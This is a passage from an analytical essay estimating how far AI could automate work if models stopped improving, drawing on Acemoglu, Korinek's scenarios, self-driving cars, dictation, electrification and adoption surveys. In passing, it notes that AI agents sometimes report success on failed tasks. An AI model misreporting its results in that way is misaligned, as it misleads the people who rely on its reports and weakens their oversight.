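Acemoglu's first factor, exposure, could plausibly be twice as high. Penn Wharton Budget Model notes that its 40% estimate is almost double his, although both use Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. But faster adoption cannot turn 20% exposure into the automation of most work, so anyone who believes that engineers could automate most work with existing models has to reject his first factor.

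Accounts also differ on what the 5% measures. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as work that AI would replace when he introduced the essay. In MoneyWeek, Acemoglu says this share will be "heavily affected", and the 20% it comes from includes tasks that AI would only help people with. On that reading, AI would fully take over less than 5%.

### Objections, and why he keeps the figure

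*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. Acemoglu concedes part of this in his column, where he allows for larger effects if AI transforms scientific discovery or creates many new tasks and products. The objection weakens his GDP forecast more than the 5% figure, because a new drug or a new kind of product can make a country richer without taking over any task that people do now.

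A bigger problem for the 5% is that his inputs are old. The 23% is for computer vision, which usually costs a firm more to adapt than a language model does. The 27% saving comes from early chatbots and assistants that answered one request at a time. Agents that work alone for hours could save much more on some tasks, although checking their work would use up part of the saving.

According to Inc. Russia, Acemoglu accepts that models have improved faster than he and other experts expected. He keeps the forecast because he sees few applications that firms can easily install and that change how they produce things, and the gains have not shown up in national productivity statistics. His May 2026 World Bank slides, *Not All Is Well with AI*, include an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56% faster, but he describes the overall results as mixed. In Lichtenberg (2026),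 *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, he objects that most productivity research covers easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He thinks very large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence.

His experience with dictation software shows why he doubts that firms will automate tasks completely. Inc. Russia reports that he has used the program Dragon since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. One version was advertised as 99% accurate, but a wrong word could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every email in full. A 200-word email would contain about two errors. No estimate of exposure includes the time spent on this checking.

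His argument about statistics is weaker. If AI did 1% of all work and cut the cost of that work by 14.4%, the gain would be about 0.14% of output. National accounts move by more than that for many other reasons, so the gain would be too small to notice. Early statistics could look the same whether AI eventually did 5% of all work or 50%.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues build a model that turns assumptions of this kind into forecasts for wages and jobs. They published it through the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with an interest in how people see AI, though Acemoglu was among the economists who commented on a draft. In the model, the share of work done with AI is m × d, where m is the share of work AI can affect and d is the share of that work people do with it. They then assume how much of the work done with AI is done by AI alone.

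| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (m) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that done with AI (d) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| All work done by AI alone | 0.7–1.3% | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The columns for 2030 are assumptions, and the researchers attach no probabilities to them. They also asked 10,980 American adults about AI's future abilities and use, and the median answers were close to the "substantial" column. The modest scenario adds slightly more to GDP than Acemoglu's forecast. The starting point also fits his forecast, because if AI replaced 5% of work at a steady rate over ten years from 2024, it would have replaced about 1% by mid-2026.

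The 50% in the extreme scenario is near the top of what raters thought possible in 2023 with GPT-4 and added software. If they were right, AI could do 30% of all work in 2030 without any gain in ability since 2023, provided that people used it for 60% of the tasks it could do. If models stopped improving, that rate of use (d) could still rise, while the share of tasks AI could do (m) would stay near what engineers could achieve by building around the existing model. At m = 50%, AI would do 10% of all work even at the modest scenario's 20% rate of use, twice Acemoglu's figure.

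Besides m and d, the economic results of the extreme scenario depend on the productivity gain on each AI-assisted task. The scenario assumes that this gain rises to 0.80 in logarithms, which makes each task about 2.2 times as productive. In the modest scenario the gain stays at 0.30, or about 1.35 times. Better models would presumably supply most of the increase to 0.80, so if models stopped improving, the extreme scenario's use of AI would raise GDP by less than 32%.

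### Models in which automation follows computing power

In another family of models, the share of work AI can do grows with computing power. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published one called GATE in 2025. In GATE, AI learns to do more tasks as developers train it with more effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Running the trained system on each task takes further computing power. The profits pay for more chips, which allow more training, and this cycle can lead to extremely fast growth.

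If models are frozen, training stops and this cycle ends. The share of tasks that AI can do stays the same, and new chips only let existing models do more of those tasks. If only methods are frozen, developers can still train with more chips, so the share keeps rising, but more slowly. Suppose better algorithms had supplied half of the growth in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. Each further tenfold increase would then take twice as long. Progress would slow further because each gain from reinforcement learning takes more compute than the last.

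How much richer could a country become if AI did a fixed share of tasks and did them for nothing? The answer depends on how easily people can make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that tasks mostly need one another, as a building needs both drawings and bricklaying. In a simplified economy where workers do everything at first, total output is then

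Y = 1 ÷ [f² ÷ A + (1 − f)² ÷ H],

where f is the share of work that AI takes over, A is the output of those tasks and H is the output of the tasks left to people. If A becomes unlimited, the first term disappears, and H sets the limit.

| Share of work AI does for nothing (f) | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times |
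| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |

These are upper limits, since they ignore the cost of computing and the time it takes to retrain people. Even so, in this kind of model a fixed capability raises output only once, however much, and then output reaches a ceiling. Explosive growth would require f to keep rising towards 100%, which frozen AI systems rule out. Estimates of the elasticity range from below one to above one. Above one, this ceiling would not exist, because people could buy ever more of what AI makes and do without the rest.

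### Tasks disappear faster than jobs

AI can do many tasks but few whole jobs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that AI could do all the work, with little human oversight, in only about 1% of American jobs. It could do at least half but not all of the work in 41% of jobs, some but less than half in 29%, and none in the remaining 29%.

An employer can sometimes give the remaining work to fewer people, but customers may buy more if prices fall. Suppose AI takes over 60% of the hours a law firm spends drafting each contract. The firm would need the same number of lawyers if clients ordered 2.5 times as many contracts, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If orders rose by half, it would need 60% as many lawyers. Demand for tax returns can hardly grow that much, since people need one a year, but demand for software or legal advice might.

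The kind of task matters as well. Korinek and colleagues cite research by Autor and Thompson, who argue that automating the simple parts of a job makes the remaining work more expert and better paid, whereas automating the expert parts lowers both skill and pay. An accountant who no longer types in receipts might gain, and a translator who only corrects machine output might lose. Noahpinion's *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?* compares AI to a machine tool for the mind, which takes over tasks but needs someone to operate it. The comparison fits a chatbot better than an agent that returns a finished project after several hours.

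New work can also replace some of the work that is lost. Korinek and colleagues draw on estimates that in the United States, people gained roughly as many new tasks as they lost to automation between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as many between 1987 and 2017. Workers also do not move easily. Among unemployed people who find a job, 28% of sales and office workers leave office and professional work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed in 2030.

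### What physical work leaves out

Estimated exposure is low in manual jobs because language models can't do physical work such as laying bricks. The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts it at 13.1% in maintenance and repair, 9.7% in farming, 8.9% in construction and 2.6% in cleaning buildings. Acemoglu expects manufacturing and construction to take longer to automate than office work because they need precise movement. In *The world needs a pro-human AI agenda*, published in Mint, he writes that AI and computer vision would first have to advance enough to be combined with robots for this work.

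Korinek and colleagues count 62.4% of American workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations. If AI could do work only in those occupations, it would have to do about 80% of that work to do half of all work (0.5 ÷ 0.624). Automating most white-collar work is therefore much easier than automating most work. The split between cognitive and physical work is rough, because nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers although they spend much of the day with patients and pupils, while a warehouse supervisor's paperwork counts as physical work. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. If robotics stalled too, most people now doing physical work would keep doing it.

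### Scenarios for governments

Governments have to plan without knowing which of these estimates is right. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine how different outcomes would affect US federal debt. Their four scenarios combine faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job losses and a larger share of income for the owners of capital. They range from a moderate rise in GDP with little loss of employment to much faster growth with persistently high unemployment. In one scenario, according to the Harvard Gazette, AI keeps about 3 million people, or 2% of the labour force, out of work at any given time. By comparison, competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs in total between 2000 and 2007.

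The three economists give no probabilities, and they base their scenarios on economic effects rather than on what AI can do. Several of the scenarios could in principle happen even if AI stopped improving. If firms kept adopting the same technology for 20 years, jobs might disappear steadily without fast economic growth. Elmendorf expects significant job losses over the next couple of decades, but he expects most of the people affected to find new work.

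Two official sets of scenarios do start from AI's abilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths for AI up to 2030 in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a report for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The first path is called "Progress Stalls", and in the others progress slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues intend the four paths as a starting point for studying AI's effects.

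The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has no scenario in which AI stops improving, but in "Slow Burn" progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, and there is less disruption. That could still be a lot of work. If AI outperformed people at 40% of the cognitive tasks in an economy like America's, it could do about a quarter of all work, five times Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. Disruption would then stay low only if firms adopted AI slowly or gave the people it displaced other work.

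## How long did earlier automation take once the main invention existed?

Acemoglu bases his ten-year forecast partly on how slowly electricity and computers spread. Other sceptics point to self-driving cars, which seemed nearly finished for more than a decade. These comparisons are a good guide to what would happen if AI stopped improving only if engineers spent those years refining and installing an invention that already existed, and often they were also waiting for better inventions.

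### From desert races to paid rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself along a 142-mile desert course. The best entry covered about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles finished a similar course, and progress looked very fast.

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | Five vehicles finish a 132-mile desert course |
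| November 2007 | Six vehicles finish a 60-mile course through a mock town with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that later becomes the company Waymo |
| October 2015 | A Google car carries a passenger alone on public streets in Austin |
| December 2018 | Waymo starts charging for rides near Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| October 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix |

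Going from the mock town to a driverless service that anyone in one city could use took 13 years. Growth was slow for a few more years and then became rapid. According to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and over 500,000 a week across 15 markets in 2026.

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter. By the company's own count, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

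Waymo's service is still tiny compared with all driving. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 200 million are about 0.006% of the total. Bloomberg's fleet estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. Waymo also has to prepare each place separately, first with drivers who map the streets and then with test rides. In San Diego it started with about 50 square miles, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Even in established areas, the cars often drive empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, with no passenger on nearly half the miles.

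### Why rare situations took most of the time

A driver may go years without meeting a mattress on the motorway or a police officer directing cars through a red light, but there are so many kinds of rare event that a car meets one fairly often.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, and each comes up once every ten million miles. Together they come up once every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for a typical American. A car that handles everything else perfectly could therefore give flawless demonstrations for months. But human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash only once every 265,000 miles. To match them, the car could have an injury crash in no more than one in 26 of the strange situations. Matching Waymo's 2026 rate would lower that limit to about one in 150.

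Engineers also had few chances to learn from each kind of situation. Google's cars took until 2015 to drive their first million miles by themselves. At that pace, the fleet in the example would take about ten times as long, on average, to meet any particular kind of situation once. Fixing problems one kind at a time would have taken far too long, so engineers needed simulation and a system that could handle situations it had never met.

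Proving that the car was safe took time as well. If human drivers have a fatal crash about once every 100 million miles, a company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one for it to be 95% confident that they do better. (At the human rate, the chance of driving that far without a fatal crash is e⁻³, or about 5%.) Waymo had only just reached about that distance by mid-2026.

### Refinement or new inventions?

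The winner of the 2005 driverless-car race used some machine learning to judge which ground was safe to drive on, but programmers had written much of its behaviour by hand. In 2012 a deep neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2015 Google researchers were using such networks to detect pedestrians. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, and Waymo's researchers later used it to predict how other road users would move. Laser sensors and computer chips also improved greatly.

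Methods and models both improved during those 13 years, so the period was not a stall. Nobody knows whether engineers could have built today's service with the algorithms of 2007. If they could have, it would probably have taken them longer, so the comparison makes the prospects for automation during a stall look worse than the usual "it took 15 years" suggests.

In other ways, the comparison with self-driving cars makes a stall in AI progress look worse than it would be. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour has to deal with a strange situation within seconds, and a mistake can kill someone. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, but they still have to stay safe while they wait. A system that processes insurance claims can set aside a strange claim and leave it for a person. If it recognises the 5% of claims that it can't handle, an insurer can use it for the other 95% straight away.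 The hard part of automating desk work is recognising the strange cases, and an AI agent that reports success on a failed task doesn't recognise them reliably.

### Dictation at 99%

Dictation is closer to office work, because it turns speech into text and a mistake rarely hurts anyone. Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of Acemoglu's July essay, contains his fullest account of Dragon, the dictation program he has long relied on. The 1997 version, Dragon NaturallySpeaking, was the first to follow continuous speech, while earlier versions required a pause after each word. Its makers, James and Janet Baker, had given up trying to program grammar and meaning into the computer and instead had it predict the most likely text for the sounds. Even on the slow computers of the time, Acemoglu found it about 95% accurate.

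Even with the 99% accuracy claimed for Dragon 16, he had to reread everything because the program did not show him which words were wrong. The table shows what per-word accuracy means for a 200-word email, assuming errors are independent.

| Words correct | Errors expected in the email | Chance that the email has no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | about 1 in 28,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
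| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Raising dictation accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the errors, but 87% of emails still contain at least one. Errors would have to fall another hundredfold for someone to send emails unread and have only one in 50 contain an error. Acemoglu adds that the 99% applies to ideal conditions and ignores trouble with the various programs people dictate into. The remaining errors also tend to involve harder cases, such as words that sound alike and unusual expressions.

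But dictation was useful long before it was reliable enough to leave unchecked. Typing 200 words at 40 words a minute takes five minutes. Speaking them takes about a minute and a half and rereading them less than a minute, so someone who dictates and then corrects two words finishes in about half the time. Acemoglu kept working this way for nearly 30 years. His example is good evidence that 99% accuracy is too low for full automation, and fairly good evidence that it is enough to automate most of the typing.

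Acemoglu also blames the companies involved for much of the delay. The Belgian firm Lernout & Hauspie, whose founders were later convicted of fraud, bought Dragon in 2000 and went bankrupt within months. The next owner, which became Nuance, turned from consumers to hospitals and large firms. Microsoft bought Nuance in 2022 and, in his view, did the same. He thinks dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better than in 2000 and far behind what the underlying technology would allow. This delay came from one unlucky company in a small market. Many AI companies now compete to sell office tools, so the same run of failures is less likely to hold all of them back.

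Speech recognition did improve, largely because researchers changed the method. Early Dragon users read aloud to the program first so it could adapt to their voice. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, works in many languages without this step. It was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, according to Communications of the ACM. Microsoft researchers had already reached 94% accuracy on a standard set of recordings in 2016, according to Scientific American, and professional transcribers did no better on the same test.

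People still had to check transcripts after software reached that parity. Errors in older programs were usually wrong words, whereas Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Fortune (2024) describes a study by Allison Koenecke and Mona Sloane, who found that nearly 40% of these invented sentences were harmful or concerning. In one recording, a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and the software added a sentence about a piece of a cross. The new method reduced the total number of errors but made some of them harder to find, because the invented sentences look normal.

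Automatic transcription still saves a lot of work. Language Log's *The state of speech-to-text* estimates that accurate transcription by hand takes about three hours of labour per hour of audio, even with good software and training.

### Factories that kept their shafts

The electricity comparison comes mostly from the economic historian Paul David. In a paper on the dynamo (an electrical generator) and the computer, David (1990) notes that central power stations opened in New York and London in 1881, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power driving factory machines around 1900. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

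In steam factories, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. As History News Network explains, owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and left the shafts in place. They saved some fuel, but the work hardly changed.

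The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this shift to between 1880 and 1930. He found that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same workers and equipment. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run only those they needed, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. They could also build lighter, single-story factories, since the ceiling no longer had to hold up heavy shafts.

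To get these gains, owners had to replace buildings and machines that still worked. David argues that many waited until the old plant wore out, and that new and fast-growing industries moved first. Managers, architects and electricians had to learn to design and run the new kind of factory, and electricity had to become cheap enough to justify the change. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that American manufacturing productivity accelerated sharply after the First World War. A later version (2003) describes the three decades before it as a "productivity pause". David and Wright also note that wages rose when mass immigration ended, which gave employers another reason to rebuild, so electricity was not the only cause.

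Electricity supplied 80% of factory power by 1930, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina manufacturers. Its share had been 5% in 1900 and 50% in 1920, so the ratio of electric to non-electric power doubled about every five years. If the ratio of work done with AI to work done without it also doubled about every five years, starting from the 1.4% share that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026, the share done with AI would reach half in about 30 years.

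Counting from 1881 probably exaggerates the delay, though, because the main invention was not finished then. The first stations supplied direct current, which they could not send far. Practical alternating-current motors and networks followed in the late 1880s and 1890s. If electrical technology had stopped improving in 1881, factories would have lacked a good electric motor. The years from 1900 to 1930 are a better guide to how long firms take to adopt a technology that already works.

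### Computers and the J-curve

David wrote in 1990 because economists were puzzled that computers seemed to have done little for productivity. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David pointed out that Intel's first memory chip and microprocessor, which he dates to 1969 and 1970, were about 20 years old in 1990, as the first light bulbs and power stations had been in 1900. He suggested that the gains might still be to come.

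Output per hour in American businesses grew about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then nearly 3% a year until about 2004. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied data from 1987 to 1994 on 527 large American firms and found that the productivity gains associated with computers were up to five times as large over five to seven years as over one year. They attributed the difference to changes that firms made alongside the computers, such as new ways of organising work.

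But while firms reorganised, computers became hundreds of times faster, their prices fell, and the internet connected them. Part of the faster growth after 1995 came from the rapid improvement of the computers themselves. So, as with self-driving cars, we can't tell from computers how long reorganisation would have taken if the technology had stopped improving.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why a useful technology can at first look useless or even harmful in productivity statistics. To get much out of it, a firm has to spend on training, new procedures and custom software. Official statistics count the cost of this work but often leave out most of what it produces.

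Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign the process, and output falls to $9 million a year. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the redesign is valuable. In the third year all 100 employees use the new process and produce $12 million, so measured productivity is 20% above where it started and the firm has earned back the $2 million it gave up. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs past its old level, roughly like the letter J. During the climb, the statistics overstate the firm's productivity because they don't count the earlier redesign as an input. The three economists corrected for hidden investment connected with computers and software and found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

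*Computer and Dynamo* (David, 1989) had raised the same measurement problem for both technologies. The problem is another reason to doubt Acemoglu's argument from national statistics. But a firm that wastes its money on AI also shows a dip, and the statistics can't be used to distinguish waste from an investment that will pay off until the gains arrive or fail to.

### Two different delays

In each case, it took time for engineers to make the technology reliable enough for the job, and then more time for people to reorganise work around it.

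| Technology | Making it reliable enough | Reorganising work around it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxis | 13 to 15 years (2005–07 to 2020) | 6 years so far, with 0.006% of US miles |
| Dictation | 29 years so far, for text that nobody rereads | Little to reorganise for one user |
| Factory electricity | 10 to 20 years (1881 to the 1890s) | 20 to 30 years (1900 to 1920–30) |
| Computers | About 10 years, from the microprocessor to the IBM PC of 1981 | About 15 years across the economy, and 5 to 7 for the full gains in large firms |

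The dates are rough because deciding where each delay begins and ends is a matter of judgement. Excluding dictation, which is still unfinished, it took about 10 to 20 years to make the technology reliable and 15 to 30 to reorganise work around it. These delays can overlap, since a firm can begin to reorganise around a system that still needs checking. People who argue that AI will be slow also tend to choose slow cases. Spreadsheets are a faster example. VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, appeared in 1979, and spreadsheets were a standard tool for accountants about a decade later. They did one clear job, and an accountant could start using one without asking anyone else to change.

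Acemoglu thinks AI could take longer than electricity because firms have to divide tasks between people and models, teach professionals to work with the models, and decide what they want from AI. According to Huxiu, he also expects some firms to lose time trying to automate whole jobs before this is possible. The economist Joshua Gans agrees in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that electricity did not raise productivity much until whole systems changed, which took decades.

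### How much faster is software?

One reply is that AI is software, so firms don't have to replace their buildings to use it. After the American Century, a history blog, notes that the electrical system took more than fifty years to build, partly because workers had to wire millions of buildings. That system then made it much easier to adopt digital technology quickly. AI companies can also sell over the internet to firms that already have computers and electronic records. Some people add that AI can write the code that connects it to each firm's systems.

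This removes one part of the second delay. An office with an old claims system can switch when its software contract ends, usually within a few years, whereas a factory building could last for several decades. A working system can also spread quickly. Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years even though it had to buy cars and map streets, which a company that sells office agents doesn't have to do.

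A technology that needs no new buildings can still take years to produce large gains. Firms could put computers in existing offices, but these gains came only about 15 years after the IBM PC. Much of the work was changing what people did. Suppose a firm needs 24 months to adopt an AI agent. It spends eight months programming connections and the other 16 deciding who is responsible for mistakes, testing, retraining staff and running the old and new processes side by side. If AI cuts the programming time by 90%, the project still takes almost 17 months. Even instant programming would save only a third of the time. AI might help with the testing too, but managers would still have to agree to the changes.

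Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the later stages of adoption determine the pace of automation. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, unless there is some future break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. A stall in AI progress would rule out that exception, so his argument applies more strongly to a stall than to continued progress.

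Software shortens the first delay mainly because engineers can test it on old work. An insurer that decides a million claims a year and keeps ten years of records has about 100 examples of any type of claim that comes up once in 100,000. Engineers can run the agent on all ten million claims in days or weeks, and each fix to the harness applies to every copy. Google had no record of ten million miles of driving on which to test its early cars. But some of the insurer's recorded decisions were wrong, and the records may leave out the phone call that settled an unusual case. Connecting the agent to more systems doesn't help it recognise when a case is unusual.

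The two delays would therefore probably shrink by different amounts. For routine desk work with good records, where mistakes do little harm and a person can handle unusual cases, engineers might need only two to five years to make late-2026 systems reliable enough, since those systems already complete some of this work. Where mistakes are serious or take years to appear, ten years or more still seems realistic, and some of this work might never become safe to leave unchecked if models stop improving. Reorganisation might take 10 to 15 years across the economy, compared with 15 to 30 in the past. These figures are guesses from four imperfect comparisons.

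New firms could shorten the second delay. An accountancy firm that starts with agents has no old process to redesign, just as the new industries of the 1910s could build electric factories without scrapping steam ones. But the new firm has to win clients from firms they already trust, and it needs experienced people to check the agents' work. Existing firms can be slow and still keep most of their customers for years.

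## How fast are firms adopting AI, and would a stall speed or slow them?

Estimates of AI adoption in 2026 range from about one in four American firms to nearly nine in ten organisations worldwide. Firms that use AI mostly use it for a small part of their work. If AI stopped improving, firms could still make more use of its existing abilities, and the speed of automation would depend on how quickly they did so.

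### Many firms, few hours

The US Census Bureau runs the broadest American survey of firms' AI use. Every two weeks it asks 200,000 businesses, from a sample of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025, 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October.

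The answers depend heavily on the wording. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. It then asked about AI used in "any of its business functions", and about 30% of firms that size said yes by February 2026. Most of the increase must come from the new question. In October 2026, an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The results barely moved, at 24.2% and then 25.0%.

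A count of firms also gives small firms the same weight as large ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

Other sources report much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of the firms used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, based on spending records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. Those records cover only Ramp's customers and miss free tools. McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found regular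 use at 89% of organisations. Yotzov and colleagues attribute such differences to timing, wording, the mix of firms and who answers.

The share of working hours spent using AI is far lower than the share of people who use it for work. American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, according to research cited by the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used it for work that November. If both figures describe roughly the same workers, users spent about 14% of their hours on it, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged only an hour and a half a week.

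| What the survey counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that regularly use AI somewhere | May–June 2026 | 89% |
| Firms that use AI, according to their executives | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | 69% |
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Organisations scaling up agents in IT | May–June 2026 | 12% |
| Organisations scaling up agents in manufacturing | May–June 2026 | 3% |
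| American working hours that use generative AI | August 2025 | 5.7% |

IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that McKinsey's respondents most often reported scaling up agents in IT, followed by knowledge management (11%) and software engineering (10%). Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up agents in some part of the business rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the 2,473 American small-business owners in a Goldman Sachs survey used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

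About nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Such forecasts have tended to be too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

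The share of firms using AI is growing quickly by historical standards. In the Census figures, the ratio of firms that use AI to firms that do not rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in under 11 months, doubling about every 16 or 17 months. The equivalent ratio for electric power in factories took about five years to double. At the recent pace, half of American firms would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by 2033. These shares would include a firm whose owner drafts one letter with a chatbot, so they are a poor measure of how much work AI would do.

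### Where the gains in programming went

Software companies adopted AI early, and their tools record almost everything developers do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to check before it is merged into the product.

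The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold by April 2026. A small part of the gain came when developers first used the tools, and most built up with further use.

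The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance, but this measure would not capture slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

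The measure used by He and colleagues stops when code enters the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work past that point, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar one from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

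| What they counted | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote far more code, but much of the gain disappeared between the pull request and the release, where people decide what to build, check that the parts work together and launch the product. New apps became more common in most of the four large app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

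Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a production model in which code and human effort can hardly replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = [½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³]^(−1/3),

where C is the amount of code and H is the amount of human work done on it, both relative to their level before AI. If C rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If people also got through 50% more checking and launching (H = 1.5), output would rise by 80%.

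A company with frozen models could still get that last kind of gain by reorganising how it checks and launches software, but removing people from the process is contentious. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes some developers who see human review as the bottleneck and others who insist that people must remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its agents that people must not review code.

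The count of releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more new features than it used to. The GitHub data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use. Both studies still suggest that doubling output at one step of a job can lead to a much smaller gain in the finished work.

### What slows a firm down

Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, complains in Mint that his bank has yet to build a chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer before he angrily demands a person. Unlike a chatbot that only explains the bank's fees, this one would need his account records, a connection to a payment system that may be decades old, and authority to reverse a transaction. The bank would also have to accept the loss when the chatbot reversed the wrong one.

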